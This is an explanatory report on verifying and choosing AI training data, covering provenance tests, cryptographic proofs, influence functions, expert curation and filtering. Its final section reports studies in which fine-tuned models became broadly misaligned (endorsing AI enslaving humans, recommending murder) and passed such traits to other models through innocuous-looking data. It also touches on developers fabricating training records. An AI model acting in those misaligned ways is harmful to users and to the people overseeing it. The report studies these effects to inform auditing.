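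The tester calculates a model's log-likelihood for each text in a sample of the training data, then measures the rank correlation between these scores and the texts' positions in the training order. Subtracting a reference model's scores, as in membership inference, reduces the text needed about tenfold. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so an unrelated model's scores should not correlate with the order, and the tester can calculate the exact risk of a false positive, as with a randomly chosen marker.

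The correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but a tester can use many texts. With a million passages, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.001 in either direction, so 0.01 would be ten times the usual fluctuation. For the mislabelled Pythia model, the p-value for the corpus with duplicates was 10^−60.

Kuditipudi and colleagues designed the test to show that one model derives from another. If a company takes an open model, trains it further and presents it as its own, the order of the original model's training data should still be detectable. They ran the test on more than 40 models that other people had made from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. Three of the models that came closest to escaping detection had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

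Identifying a model from its writing alone is harder. One version of the test searches the model's output for phrases from different parts of the training order, and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another repeats the end of the training with the data in different orders, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained models do. With only 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the second version gave a median p-value of about 0.001, though the results varied widely.

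A strong correlation is good evidence that the developer's ordered list is genuine, but it doesn't prove the list is complete. The test also works only if the developer has kept the order and is willing to share it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer who won't reveal the whole corpus could disclose the order of a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Cryptographic proofs

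A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that it trained a model on certain data without revealing the data or the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment to each, a short code that fixes the contents but keeps them secret. It then expresses the calculations in a training update as equations and proves that the equations hold for the committed data and weights.

Most of these calculations multiply large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how a procedure called sumcheck lets a checker verify such a sum without adding it up again. In each round, the developer sends a short formula and the checker replies with a random number. Each round halves the number of terms left, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A developer that gave a false total would have to keep its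 later answers consistent with random numbers it couldn't predict, and would almost certainly fail. For functions that are hard to write as sums and products, the developer instead proves that each input and output appear together in a public table.

Checking a proof takes seconds or less, but producing one is very slow. Provers usually work with whole numbers up to about 256 bits long, while AI chips are designed for numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation.

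Researchers have so far proved full training updates only for small models. The Kaizen system needs about 15 minutes per update for an image classifier with 10 million weights, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that another system, zkDL, takes less than a second per update for a network of about that size. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached 13 billion weights by proving a less compute-intensive kind of fine-tuning, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights.

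| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | A full training update | 10 million weights | 882 seconds per update |
| zkDL | A full training update | 10 million weights | Under 1 second per update |
| zkLoRA | A fine-tuning update to a small set of extra weights | 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds per update, plus 156–554 seconds for commitments |
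| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen texts | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds per test, plus a one-time commitment to the weights |

The zkLoRA times are for updates that each used a single text, and Xia and colleagues estimate that the proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the update. They also list a newer system, VFT, that takes 17 to 31 seconds per update on two to four graphics processors and can combine the proofs for a whole fine-tuning run into one certificate.

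These systems are still far too slow to prove pretraining. The late stage of OLMo 2 1B that Banaei and colleagues repeated had 23,852 updates, each using 512 chunks of text. At zkLoRA's 122 seconds per chunk, one processor would need about 47 years to prove that stage, and zkLoRA's kind of training takes less computation than pretraining.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving only how the finished model scores particular texts. In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves what log-likelihood the model gives them. The figure of 131 seconds is the sum of separately measured parts of the calculation. The proof doesn't show which data the developer used, but it could give an auditor trustworthy scores for membership inference on a secret model.

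A proof of training would be especially useful if auditors could also ask questions about the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights, proves that the training connected them, and later answers auditors' questions with further proofs. The novelist could ask whether the committed data contained a passage from her book, and check the yes-or-no answer without seeing anyone else's text. This would solve the main problem with a lookup run by the developer, but only for models small enough to make the proof of training practical. Liang and colleagues report that ZkAudit needs 328 seconds per update for an image model with 3.5 million weights.

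Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that developers could make proofs practical for the largest models by proving only randomly chosen parts of a run. The developer would publish hashes of its intermediate calculations during training, and an auditor would later choose which calculations the developer must prove. The paper estimates that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has built the system, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include several of the largest open models.

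### Which documents caused an answer

Even a perfect proof of the training data would not show why a model warns patients about grapefruit. That is a question for training-data attribution. Its best-known method, the influence function, estimates what would happen if the developer removed one training example and trained again:

influence of *z* on *q* = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example, such as the zorvadine leaflet, and *q* is the output to explain, such as the warning. L is the loss, the negative of the log-likelihood, so it is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The gradient ∇L(*z*) lists how much the loss on the leaflet would change with a small change in each weight, and ∇L(*q*) does the same for the warning. H, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.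 The small T turns the gradient it is attached to from a column into a row, so that the multiplication gives a single number.

Suppose a model had only two weights, with gradients of (2, 1) for the warning and (1, 3) for the leaflet. If the loss curved four times as sharply for the first weight as for the second, the inverse Hessian would multiply the first weight's contribution by ¼ and the second's by 1:

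(2 × ¼ × 1) + (1 × 1 × 3) = 3.5

The first weight counts for less because the rest of the data constrains it more tightly. The result is positive, so removing the leaflet should increase the model's loss on the warning, which means the leaflet helped produce the warning. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated size of that increase.

The full calculation is impossible for a large model, because with a billion weights the Hessian would have a billion billion entries. A common shortcut, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with 2 million. Simpler methods leave out the Hessian and just compare gradients.

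The formula also assumes that training has settled at a point where any change to the weights would increase the loss. Neural networks rarely reach such a point. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore interprets the score as a measure of how the trained model responds when an example counts for more, not as a direct prediction of what retraining would produce.

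Grosse and colleagues first applied the method to large language models in 2023, using a refined version of K-FAC. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues report in *Under the Influence* (2026) that this early work found the scores depended more on surface features of the text than on its meaning. The early work relied on people to read the highest-ranked examples and judge whether they looked relevant. Newer studies retrain models to test whether the examples mattered.

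Dai and colleagues used influence functions to find the sentences that teach a model grammar, such as when to write "themselves" and not "herself". They trained five models, each with about 67 million weights, on text from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they identified the 60,000 most influential sentences among those that did not contain the pattern, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the models without them. Accuracy on the pattern fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of the same lengths. The larger drop occurred for every pattern in all five models. Removing the sentences for one pattern had little effect on the others, so the method had not just picked sentences that were good for learning in general.

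*DATE-LM* (2025) reports a similar result with much smaller groups. The training data contained deliberate errors, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". Retraining without the ten highest-ranked examples for each name reduced the model's false answers more when the rankings came from attribution methods than when they came from simpler searches.

Other results are less encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without examples of a fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions could find those examples. The highest-ranked texts were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern, and the results depended on the model and the method. They also cite earlier work in which keyword search was better at finding documents that stated a fact. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence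 scores for large language models corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting examples.

The evidence supports using influence functions to find groups of texts worth testing, but not relying on one score to decide whether a particular leaflet caused a particular warning.

### Cost, secrecy and trust in the records

Overhead is a strong objection to cryptographic proofs but a much weaker one to the alternatives. Choi and colleagues' basic checks add little overhead to training, and a developer who needs to convince a regulator may accept even a 19% delay. A developer racing competitors who keep no records would find that delay harder to accept, so companies might adopt such a system only if the law or their customers required it.

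Secrecy is a harder problem, because Choi and colleagues' checker needs access to the training data, weights and code, which companies most want to protect. They suggest that the developer could give the checker only hashes and keep the originals on a secure computer, where the tests would run. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, an AI safety research institute in California, similarly proposes running checks on machines with no network connection. It treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup if they improve enough. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how both sides of a check could inspect its code to see what information the check can reveal.

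The developer also produces nearly all of the records. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that the developer could fabricate a consistent set of them for a training run that never took place. They propose having an auditor install a device on the cables between the developer's computers. The device would hash the messages passing through during training, and the developer's records would have to match the hashes. It could not record traffic inside a single machine, and researchers still have to work out how to match the messages to the calculations.

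Most of these methods also require preparation before training begins. A developer can't go back and calculate the seed for a finished run, or fingerprint updates whose weights it never saved. The order-based test is the main exception for models already in use, if the developer shuffled its data and recorded the order.

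## The view that domain experts should choose the data

Supporters of expert choice want people who know a subject to decide what a model learns about it, so that pharmacists choose the material on medicines and archivists choose the historical records. They want to prevent mistakes in the data, whereas the methods described so far all check data that someone has already chosen. Those checks may find a mistake only after developers have trained a model on it. Cleaning up LAION-5B, for example, could not change the models already trained on it, and removing bad medical advice from a finished model may mean training it again.

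Having domain experts choose the data would also make an auditor's job easier. If a pharmacist has written down which sources to include and why, an auditor can compare the corpus with that plan.

### What archivists do

Archivists have been deciding what to keep for much longer than AI developers have. In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2019) contrast archivists' methods with the usual way of building datasets for language and image models, which is to take whatever is easy to collect. An archive starts with a mission statement that sets out which subjects or groups of people it will document. Its staff then look for that material, even if nobody has digitised it.

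At the Hoover Archives in California, committees set the mission and a more detailed policy on what to collect and where to find it. Professional curators then appraise each collection, asking whether it fits the mission, how rare it is, whether it is authentic and what future generations might learn from it. Staff go through the accepted material by folder or document and may discard items that are irrelevant or too private. Archivists record these decisions, including what they rejected.

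Jo and Gebru apply these ideas to WebText, the 8 million documents that OpenAI used to train its GPT-2 model in 2019. OpenAI collected pages that people had linked to in Reddit posts with a net score of at least three. A 2013 survey found that American Reddit users were more likely than other people to be young, male and urban, so a fairly narrow group was choosing the training data without knowing it. Jo and Gebru suggest filling the gaps with a second collection, made up of everyday English from people who seldom write online. Staff could record oral histories, send recording kits to rural areas and ask existing community archives for material. A committee that included domain experts would decide what to do with sensitive or extremist text.

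Jo and Gebru argue by analogy, since they did not build this collection or train a model on it. They also accept that archives are much smaller than most AI datasets and exist to preserve culture, while companies build datasets to make products.

### When experts arrive too late

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) gives better evidence that neglected data work does damage. The Google Research team interviewed 53 people who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection, farming, lending and wildlife conservation. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data causes further trouble later, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

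For 43.4% of them, a cascade began because AI developers made decisions that depended on a subject they did not know well. The share was 57.1% in the African group, 47.8% in the Indian group and 25% in the American group. One Indian team built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After the team deployed it, wildlife patrollers said the locations were wrong, and most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. The mistake could have sent the few available patrollers to the wrong places and left animals elsewhere unprotected. Developers usually brought in experts to collect data or to find out why a model was failing, but seldom involved them throughout.

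Some of the other cascades also involved things that people working on site would have known. Teams trained eye-disease models on spotless images, and the models failed on real images with specks of dust. By contrast, researchers collecting data from a Nordic ocean took such careful field notes that they even recorded the time of a lunch break. That note later helped them diagnose a fault and save a large part of the dataset.

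These percentages come from interviewees' own accounts, and the team found many of the interviewees through professional contacts. The study also didn't compare these projects with similar ones in which experts chose the data from the start. It shows that a lack of subject knowledge often causes trouble, but not how much of that trouble experts would prevent by choosing the data. Sambasivan and colleagues think most of the cascades were avoidable.

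### Where an expert can act

Choosing data involves several decisions, and an expert could make some of them without making the rest. The examples here imagine a hospital pharmacist helping to build a corpus about medicines:

| Decision | What the pharmacist might do |
|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Include leaflets approved by regulators and leave out a forum that sells pills |
| Writing inclusion rules | Keep only the latest version of each leaflet |
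| Labelling | Mark a page as unsafe because it gives ten times the correct dose |
| Filtering | Read a sample of what the software discarded and correct the rule if it is removing good material |
| Documenting gaps | Warn that few of the sources cover doses for children |
| Approving release | Hold the dataset back until someone has removed patients' names |

The pneumonia detector described earlier shows the value and limits of having domain experts choose the data. A radiologist planning that dataset might well have objected that pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in the other's. She would have had less reason to worry about the metal tokens, because radiologists ignore them. Domain experts don't necessarily know which shortcuts a neural network will find, so a model trained on well-chosen data still needs testing.

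### A hundred thousand years of reading

No team of experts could read a modern corpus. The pretraining mix for OLMo 2 has about 4 trillion tokens, or about 3 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 30 million words a year:

3,000,000,000,000 ÷ (250 × 60 × 2,000) = 100,000 years

A thousand experts would need a century just to read the training data, with no time to think about it. The raw web data is far larger. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, drew their samples from a 240-trillion-token collection of web pages, which would take one person 6 million years to read.

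Experts therefore have to judge a sample and leave the rest to software. They mark each document in the sample "keep" or "discard", and a program called a classifier learns to imitate their decisions. The classifier then scores every document in the corpus, and the developer keeps those above a cut-off. If an expert spends five minutes on each of 10,000 documents, the labelling takes 833 hours, less than half a working year.

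The expert should also check the documents the classifier discards, but a sample can miss many mistakes. If the classifier was wrong about 0.6% of the documents it discarded, a random sample of 500 would have a 5% chance of containing no mistakes (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). With 100 million discarded documents, 600,000 mistakes would then go unnoticed.

Developers use people's judgements to write data filters and to test them. For *OmniCorpus* (2024), a collection of web pages with text and images, people looked at samples of bad documents, wrote rules to remove them, and tested each rule on human-labelled documents. They ended up with nearly 30 rules for English and 40 for Chinese. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes using human labels to test automatic filters for Arabic text.

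Language models now do much of the labelling. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains how the American company Reflection AI filtered web pages for its first open-weight model. Staff wrote instructions for a language model to judge the quality of pages. They tested it on a small set of pages they had picked by hand to expose particular mistakes, such as rejecting a well-written page because its subject was taboo. The model's agreement with the human labels was 0.82, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It then labelled several hundred thousand pages, and Reflection used those labels to train a small classifier, which scored billions more. People did very little of the work, and the report does not describe them as experts in the subjects of the pages.

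Reflection found that different subjects need different rules. Developers often use a standard set of filters that judge a page by simple features of its text. Reflection tested these filters on the web pages about mathematics, code and science that it had chosen for its final corpus, and found that they would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each subject, or about 1.8 trillion tokens in total. Rules that work for ordinary prose can evidently remove most of the useful technical material, and a person who knows the subject is well placed to notice the loss.

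### Health data, library books and languages

Some projects already involve experts or communities in choosing or describing data. STANDING Together is an international project on bias in health datasets. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) published its recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, and *Data Fit for Health Equity* describes how the project reached them. More than 350 people from 58 countries took part in four rounds of voting, and the project settled the text at a final meeting. The working group included clinicians, computer scientists, regulators and patients, and a committee of patients and members of the public helped decide the project's scope.

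Under the recommendations, dataset makers should report the limits and biases of their data, and AI developers should actively look for ways bias could enter their systems. The recommendations are not law. Of the pharmacist's decisions, they mainly strengthen the documenting of gaps, and a company can still choose its data without asking a clinician.

*Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) is a dataset of 242 billion tokens from Harvard Library's collections, which librarians selected over generations. It shows that experts can select a useful amount of data given that much time. One person would need about 6,000 working years to read it, yet it is only about 6% as large as the OLMo 2 mix. But the librarians were choosing for human readers. A library may keep an outdated medical textbook because historians want it, and a model trained on the book could learn its advice as fact.

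BigScience, the international collaboration that released the language model BLOOM in 2022, was more concerned with who controls language data. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) proposed that organisations in many countries should look after such data and agree on the conditions for using it, so that no single developer decides for everyone. The arrangement depends on developers accepting those conditions when they could collect text from the open web instead.

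Communities can also keep control of their own material. Jo and Gebru discuss Mukurtu, a system that Indigenous communities use to store and describe their records. Members can label items in their own words, mark them as sensitive and decide who may see or circulate them. The Catawba, a Native American people, have used it for photographs of traditional dances. Jo and Gebru suggest that AI datasets could offer contributors similar choices. Here the relevant expertise comes from belonging to the community. An outside scholar might know the language well but have no right to decide what to share.

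### Choosing data by its effect

All these projects assume that people can recognise good training data. Developers often make the same assumption when they treat a collection such as Wikipedia as an example of quality and keep the web pages that a classifier rates as most similar to it. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that this method consistently improves models' scores on later tests but doesn't necessarily make them better at predicting text from the high-quality collection itself. As the title suggests, such filters may help mainly by removing junk.

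Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, went further and ignored human ideas of quality. They chose documents by estimating how each would affect a model's performance on particular tasks. Their method gives each document a weight, which is the amount by which including it should change the model's loss, or prediction error:

predicted loss = sum of the weights of the chosen documents

If three documents had weights of −0.03, +0.01 and −0.02 and there was room for two, the method would choose the first and third, because they reduce the loss. The team estimated the weights with TRAK, the attribution method described earlier, using small models with 125 million parameters. The sum treats each document's effect as fixed, whatever else is in the corpus, which is a simplification because a document matters less when others repeat its content.

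The team chose documents from C4 to make a model better at answering questions about a passage, answering trivia questions and completing a passage. A model with 1.3 billion weights trained on this selection did as well, on average, as one trained on randomly chosen text with twice the computation. Two standard methods that favour text resembling Wikipedia, books and well-regarded web pages did no better than random choice.

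For answering questions about a passage, some of the most useful documents the method chose looked worthless, including a badly written advertisement for leather sofas and a dictionary entry that kept repeating the same phrase. A human reader would probably have thrown both away. With the chosen data, the model answered 15.6% of questions on a news-reading test correctly, against 7.5% with random data, but its score on a test of everyday language understanding fell from 44.9% to 42.3%.

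This is good evidence against choosing text because it looks like an encyclopedia, but weaker evidence against having experts choose it, since they can notice a wrong dose in a well-written leaflet. People also had to choose the three tasks. If none of the tasks involves doses for children, the method won't select for documents about them. Pharmacists might therefore do more good by writing the tests and letting software find the data that improves the scores.

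Some developers are already working toward this. *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026) presents an AI agent that turns a user's description of what a model should learn into a series of choices about subject, difficulty and quality. In tests on models with 7 to 8 billion weights, training on its small selections could produce better results than training on the full pool of data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a post-training method that starts from a model's mistakes. A second AI model compares the first model's answers with reference answers and explains what kind of training data would help, and the developers then search for matching examples. A domain expert could write the description for the first system or the reference answers for the second without reading the training data.

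### Automatic filters, people and random choice

Other comparisons give conflicting results on how useful human judgement is. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), 16 AI students and professors judged about 500 documents, but how closely a filter agreed with them did not predict how good a model trained on its data would be. Reflection got a more encouraging result with Beam. Its classifier agreed with hand labels much better than a widely used one did, with an AUC of 0.913 against 0.648, and it also chose better training data. Training on the older classifier's data would have taken about 35% more computation to reach the same loss. The results may differ because Reflection's pages had clear right answers, while the quality of an ordinary web page is often debatable.

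Filtering may also matter less as computing power grows. Mohri and colleagues took 670 million tokens of raw web text and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. The filtered versions were better for small models or short training runs, but models with at least 330 million weights did best on the unfiltered text if they trained for long enough. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words the team had randomly shuffled.

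Mohri and colleagues predict that models trained on the whole 240-trillion-token collection could overtake those trained on a filtered version at around 10^30 calculations. By the usual rule of six calculations per weight for each token, that is about 300,000 times the computation used to pretrain Beam, so developers have good reason to keep filtering for now. They measured how well models predicted general text, which is a poor test of whether models give safe medical advice. Experts are best able to catch false text that looks just like good text. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that such text could do harm, although they did not find large amounts of it on the web.

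Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, tested whether an AI agent could choose data better than methods designed by people. The agent wrote selection programs, trained a small model on each selection and used the results to improve the next program. It chose about 2.6% of a collection of 553 million documents. The score was the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of new text, where lower is better:

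| Selection method | Model with 125 million weights | Model with 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent's best program for this score | 0.9475 | 0.7065 |
| Random choice | 0.9484 | 0.7055 |
| Choosing a mix of topics | 0.9550 | 0.7124 |
| Keeping text of medium difficulty | 0.9605 | 0.7267 |
| Classifier for high-quality text | 0.9954 | 0.7499 |

The agent and random choice both beat the human-designed methods at both sizes, and random choice was slightly ahead of the agent on the larger model. The comparison favours random choice in one respect, because the new text came from the same collection, which a random sample resembles most closely. On a set of 22 question-answering and reasoning tasks, another of the agent's programs scored 0.273 with the larger model, against 0.261 for random choice. That gap is about as large as the variation between training runs. Both of the agent's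 programs also chose a third to a half of their selections at random. People had already filtered the collection heavily, which left less room for any method to improve it.

The people in these comparisons were AI researchers making general judgements about quality. A clinician or archivist would bring different knowledge, and its value might appear only in tests of their own subject.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

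Some filtering is meant to keep a model from learning something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to the misuse of biology from a training corpus and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents. In one version of the filter, a classifier then checked some of these and restored the ones it classified as harmless. Experts had labelled some of the classifier's training examples. The whole filtering process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

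The filtered models did much worse on a specialist-written test of hazardous-biology knowledge, while their general abilities did not suffer. Anyone can train an open-weight model further, and people have easily undone earlier safeguards this way. The filtered models still resisted this tampering after 10,000 updates on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier methods could withstand.

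The experiment supports choosing data before training, but it is weaker evidence that experts are needed to do it. The stricter version of the filter used only the keyword list, which a language model had written, and removed 8–9% of all documents. The experts' labels mainly helped keep useful biology in the data. They may be worth having for that reason, since a crude filter could strip a medical model's training data of facts that doctors need.

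Filtering also did not stop the models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested fairly small models with multiple-choice questions about material that stands in for dangerous knowledge. They cite other studies in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably improve models' behavior. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for dispositions, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text.

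### Disagreement, pay and bias

Experts often disagree. In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), a majority of the human raters agreed about a document's quality 78.5% of the time. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed a developer working with insurance claims who thought 10–15% of past decisions were wrong but could not tell which, because two assessors could reasonably disagree. A filter trained on such decisions would learn the mistakes too.

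*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how researchers report this work, lists several ways to deal with disagreement. Researchers can take a majority vote, ask a senior expert to decide, have the labellers discuss the case or keep the whole spread of opinion. If two of three pharmacists would include a leaflet, the last method records 0.67 instead of yes, so the developer can see which documents are disputed. For *JuDGE* (2025), a dataset of Chinese court judgments, two law students checked each document, and the team dropped any on which the students disagreed. The remaining 2,505 documents are probably more reliable, but a model trained only on them might see too few difficult cases.

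The use of law students also raises the question of who counts as an expert, since they know more law than most AI developers but less than a judge. Experience can matter as much as a qualification. For example, a pharmacist knows the correct dose, but a patient may know which instruction people misread. STANDING Together involved patients for similar reasons. Who should decide depends on the decision, but the documentation should at least describe the people who made the dataset.

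Good judgement costs money. The *JuDGE* students earned an average of 45 yuan an hour. O'Brien and colleagues put the cost of the hazardous-biology test and its related datasets, which included 24,453 documents, at more than $200,000. These sums are small next to the cost of training a leading model, but developers often try to get the work for less. A health worker in India told one of the developers in Sambasivan and colleagues' study that her salary was 3,000 rupees a month whether or not she collected good data. Some field workers made data up. Clinicians who entered data had less time for their patients. Higher pay did not always help, because in a few projects it led people to collect too much of one kind of data.

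Experts have biases too. Jo and Gebru note that until the 1960s archives mostly preserved the records of governments and elites, and they accept that selective collecting gives archivists a lot of power. They answer that several people review an archive's decisions, while a single engineer may assemble an AI dataset without any review. C4's word filter, which affected dialects unevenly, shows why such review matters. Experts might have made the same mistake, but a written record of what they rejected would have made it easier to find.

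A company might also hire experts for appearances and overrule them when their choices are expensive. Jo and Gebru suggest making data collectors members of a profession with a code of ethics, as many archivists are. An archivist who breaks the code can lose their membership, which gives them a reason to refuse an employer's improper request. AI data workers would need a similar professional body, independent of the companies that employ them.

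### A trial that could settle it

A fair trial would begin with one large pool of text about a subject such as medicines. Pharmacists would label a sample and use it to train a filter. Other teams would choose the same number of tokens from the pool by a language model's general quality scores, by documents' measured effects on a small model, or at random. Every team would have the same budget, so the other teams could spend on computation what the first team spent on pharmacists.

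The organisers would train several models on each selection, because differences as small as those in *AutoData* can be due to chance. They would also need models of several sizes, since Mohri and colleagues found that the best filter changes with the amount of computation. A separate group of pharmacists would write the tests and grade the answers without knowing which model produced them. The tests should cover rare drugs, outdated advice and patients unlike those in most of the data, and the graders should count dangerous mistakes separately from ordinary ones.

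It would be especially informative to add a selection made by a language model that labels the documents using instructions written by the pharmacists. If models trained on this selection were as safe as those trained on the pharmacists' own, developers would need the experts' knowledge but much less of their time. If the pharmacists' selection led to clearly fewer dangerous mistakes, there would be a strong case for paying them to label the documents themselves.

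## Does reading the data show what a model will learn?

Open data and expert selection are most useful if people can read a text and tell what a model will learn from it. They often can when the model is learning facts, as the *Deep Ignorance* experiment with hazardous biology showed. Dispositions are harder to predict, because a model can generalize broadly from narrow examples, and in some experiments models acquired a trait from data that never mentioned it. If ordinary training data often has such effects, an auditor could read a whole corpus and still mispredict the model's behavior.

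### Insecure code and outdated birds

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with uncommented code that contained a security flaw. As a reader of the data would expect, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time on new requests. But in conversations unrelated to programming, it also claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice. On a set of test questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended, while the original model gave no such answers. The figure for GPT-4.1, a later model, was about 50%. The team calls this effect emergent misalignment.

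Training on secure code did not produce broad misalignment, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intention behind the answers. Slipping a flaw into a customer's code makes a programmer untrustworthy, while supplying a flawed example on request does not. A program that scanned the code for flaws would therefore give both datasets the same score, although only one of them caused broad misalignment.

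Other teams have produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It can also appear in models that have had no post-training, so it does not depend on one company's post-training methods. Most of these datasets were at least partly written by AI, and it is less clear how often ordinary human mistakes have the same effect.

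A careful reader would have objected to insecure code or bad medical advice anyway, even without foreseeing the Nazi ideology. Harmless facts are a harder case. In 2025 Betley and other colleagues found that training a model on outdated bird names could make it behave as if it lived in the 19th century, according to Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. An ornithologist checking the list would probably have looked for wrong names, not for this effect, though it makes sense in hindsight because the people who used those names mostly lived in that period. The effect also sometimes fails to appear when researchers repeat the training.

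*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a version of this problem that a company could easily run into. A developer deliberately trains a model to take a narrow stance, and the model also adopts a broad ideology.

### How far a bad habit spreads

The spread of a behaviour to new subjects may follow a fairly simple rule. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about others, such as home repairs. They did the same with flattery. Across models and training settings, the two rates followed roughly the same line:

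Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. α and β depend on the pair of subjects. Suppose α is −0.8 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time has a position of −0.8 for home repairs, which is a rate of 21%. If its medical rate rises to 84%, its position for home repairs rises to −0.2, which is a rate of 42%.

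When the team predicted each model's behaviour from that of the other four, the line typically explained 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% of the variation in flattery. There were exceptions, such as the step from extreme sports to medicine, where β was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the rest.

This kind of prediction needs more than the data, because someone has to train the model, measure its behaviour in the original subject, and already have worked out the line from other models. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that unsafe advice spread less when they trained only the last three layers of a model instead of all of them. A model can therefore learn a broader or narrower lesson from the same data depending on which weights the developer adjusts, and nobody could discover that by reading the data.

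### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a student can acquire its teacher's traits from output with no apparent connection to those traits. They call this subliminal learning.

In the main experiment, the teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, which was told that it loved owls. The team asked it to continue lists of numbers and collected 30,000 answers. A filter then removed every answer that did not fit a strict format of digits, spaces and basic punctuation. This removed between 23% and 38% of the answers, depending on the teacher. The team trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the owl instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, chosen at random.

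They then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 wordings. It chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The team repeated the experiment with other animals and with trees, ten in all, and every student moved towards its teacher's favourite. Numbers from a teacher without a favourite caused no such shift. Numbers from teachers with other favourites did not make students choose the owl more, and often made them choose it less.

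Teachers passed on misalignment in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code from Betley's experiments to make a misaligned teacher, then removed 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the number lists it wrote. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, against less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning for school mathematics problems. The team kept only solutions with correct answers and used another model to remove suspicious-looking ones, discarding 56% of the teacher's work. The student still gave misaligned answers, some of them recommending murder, about 8% of the time.

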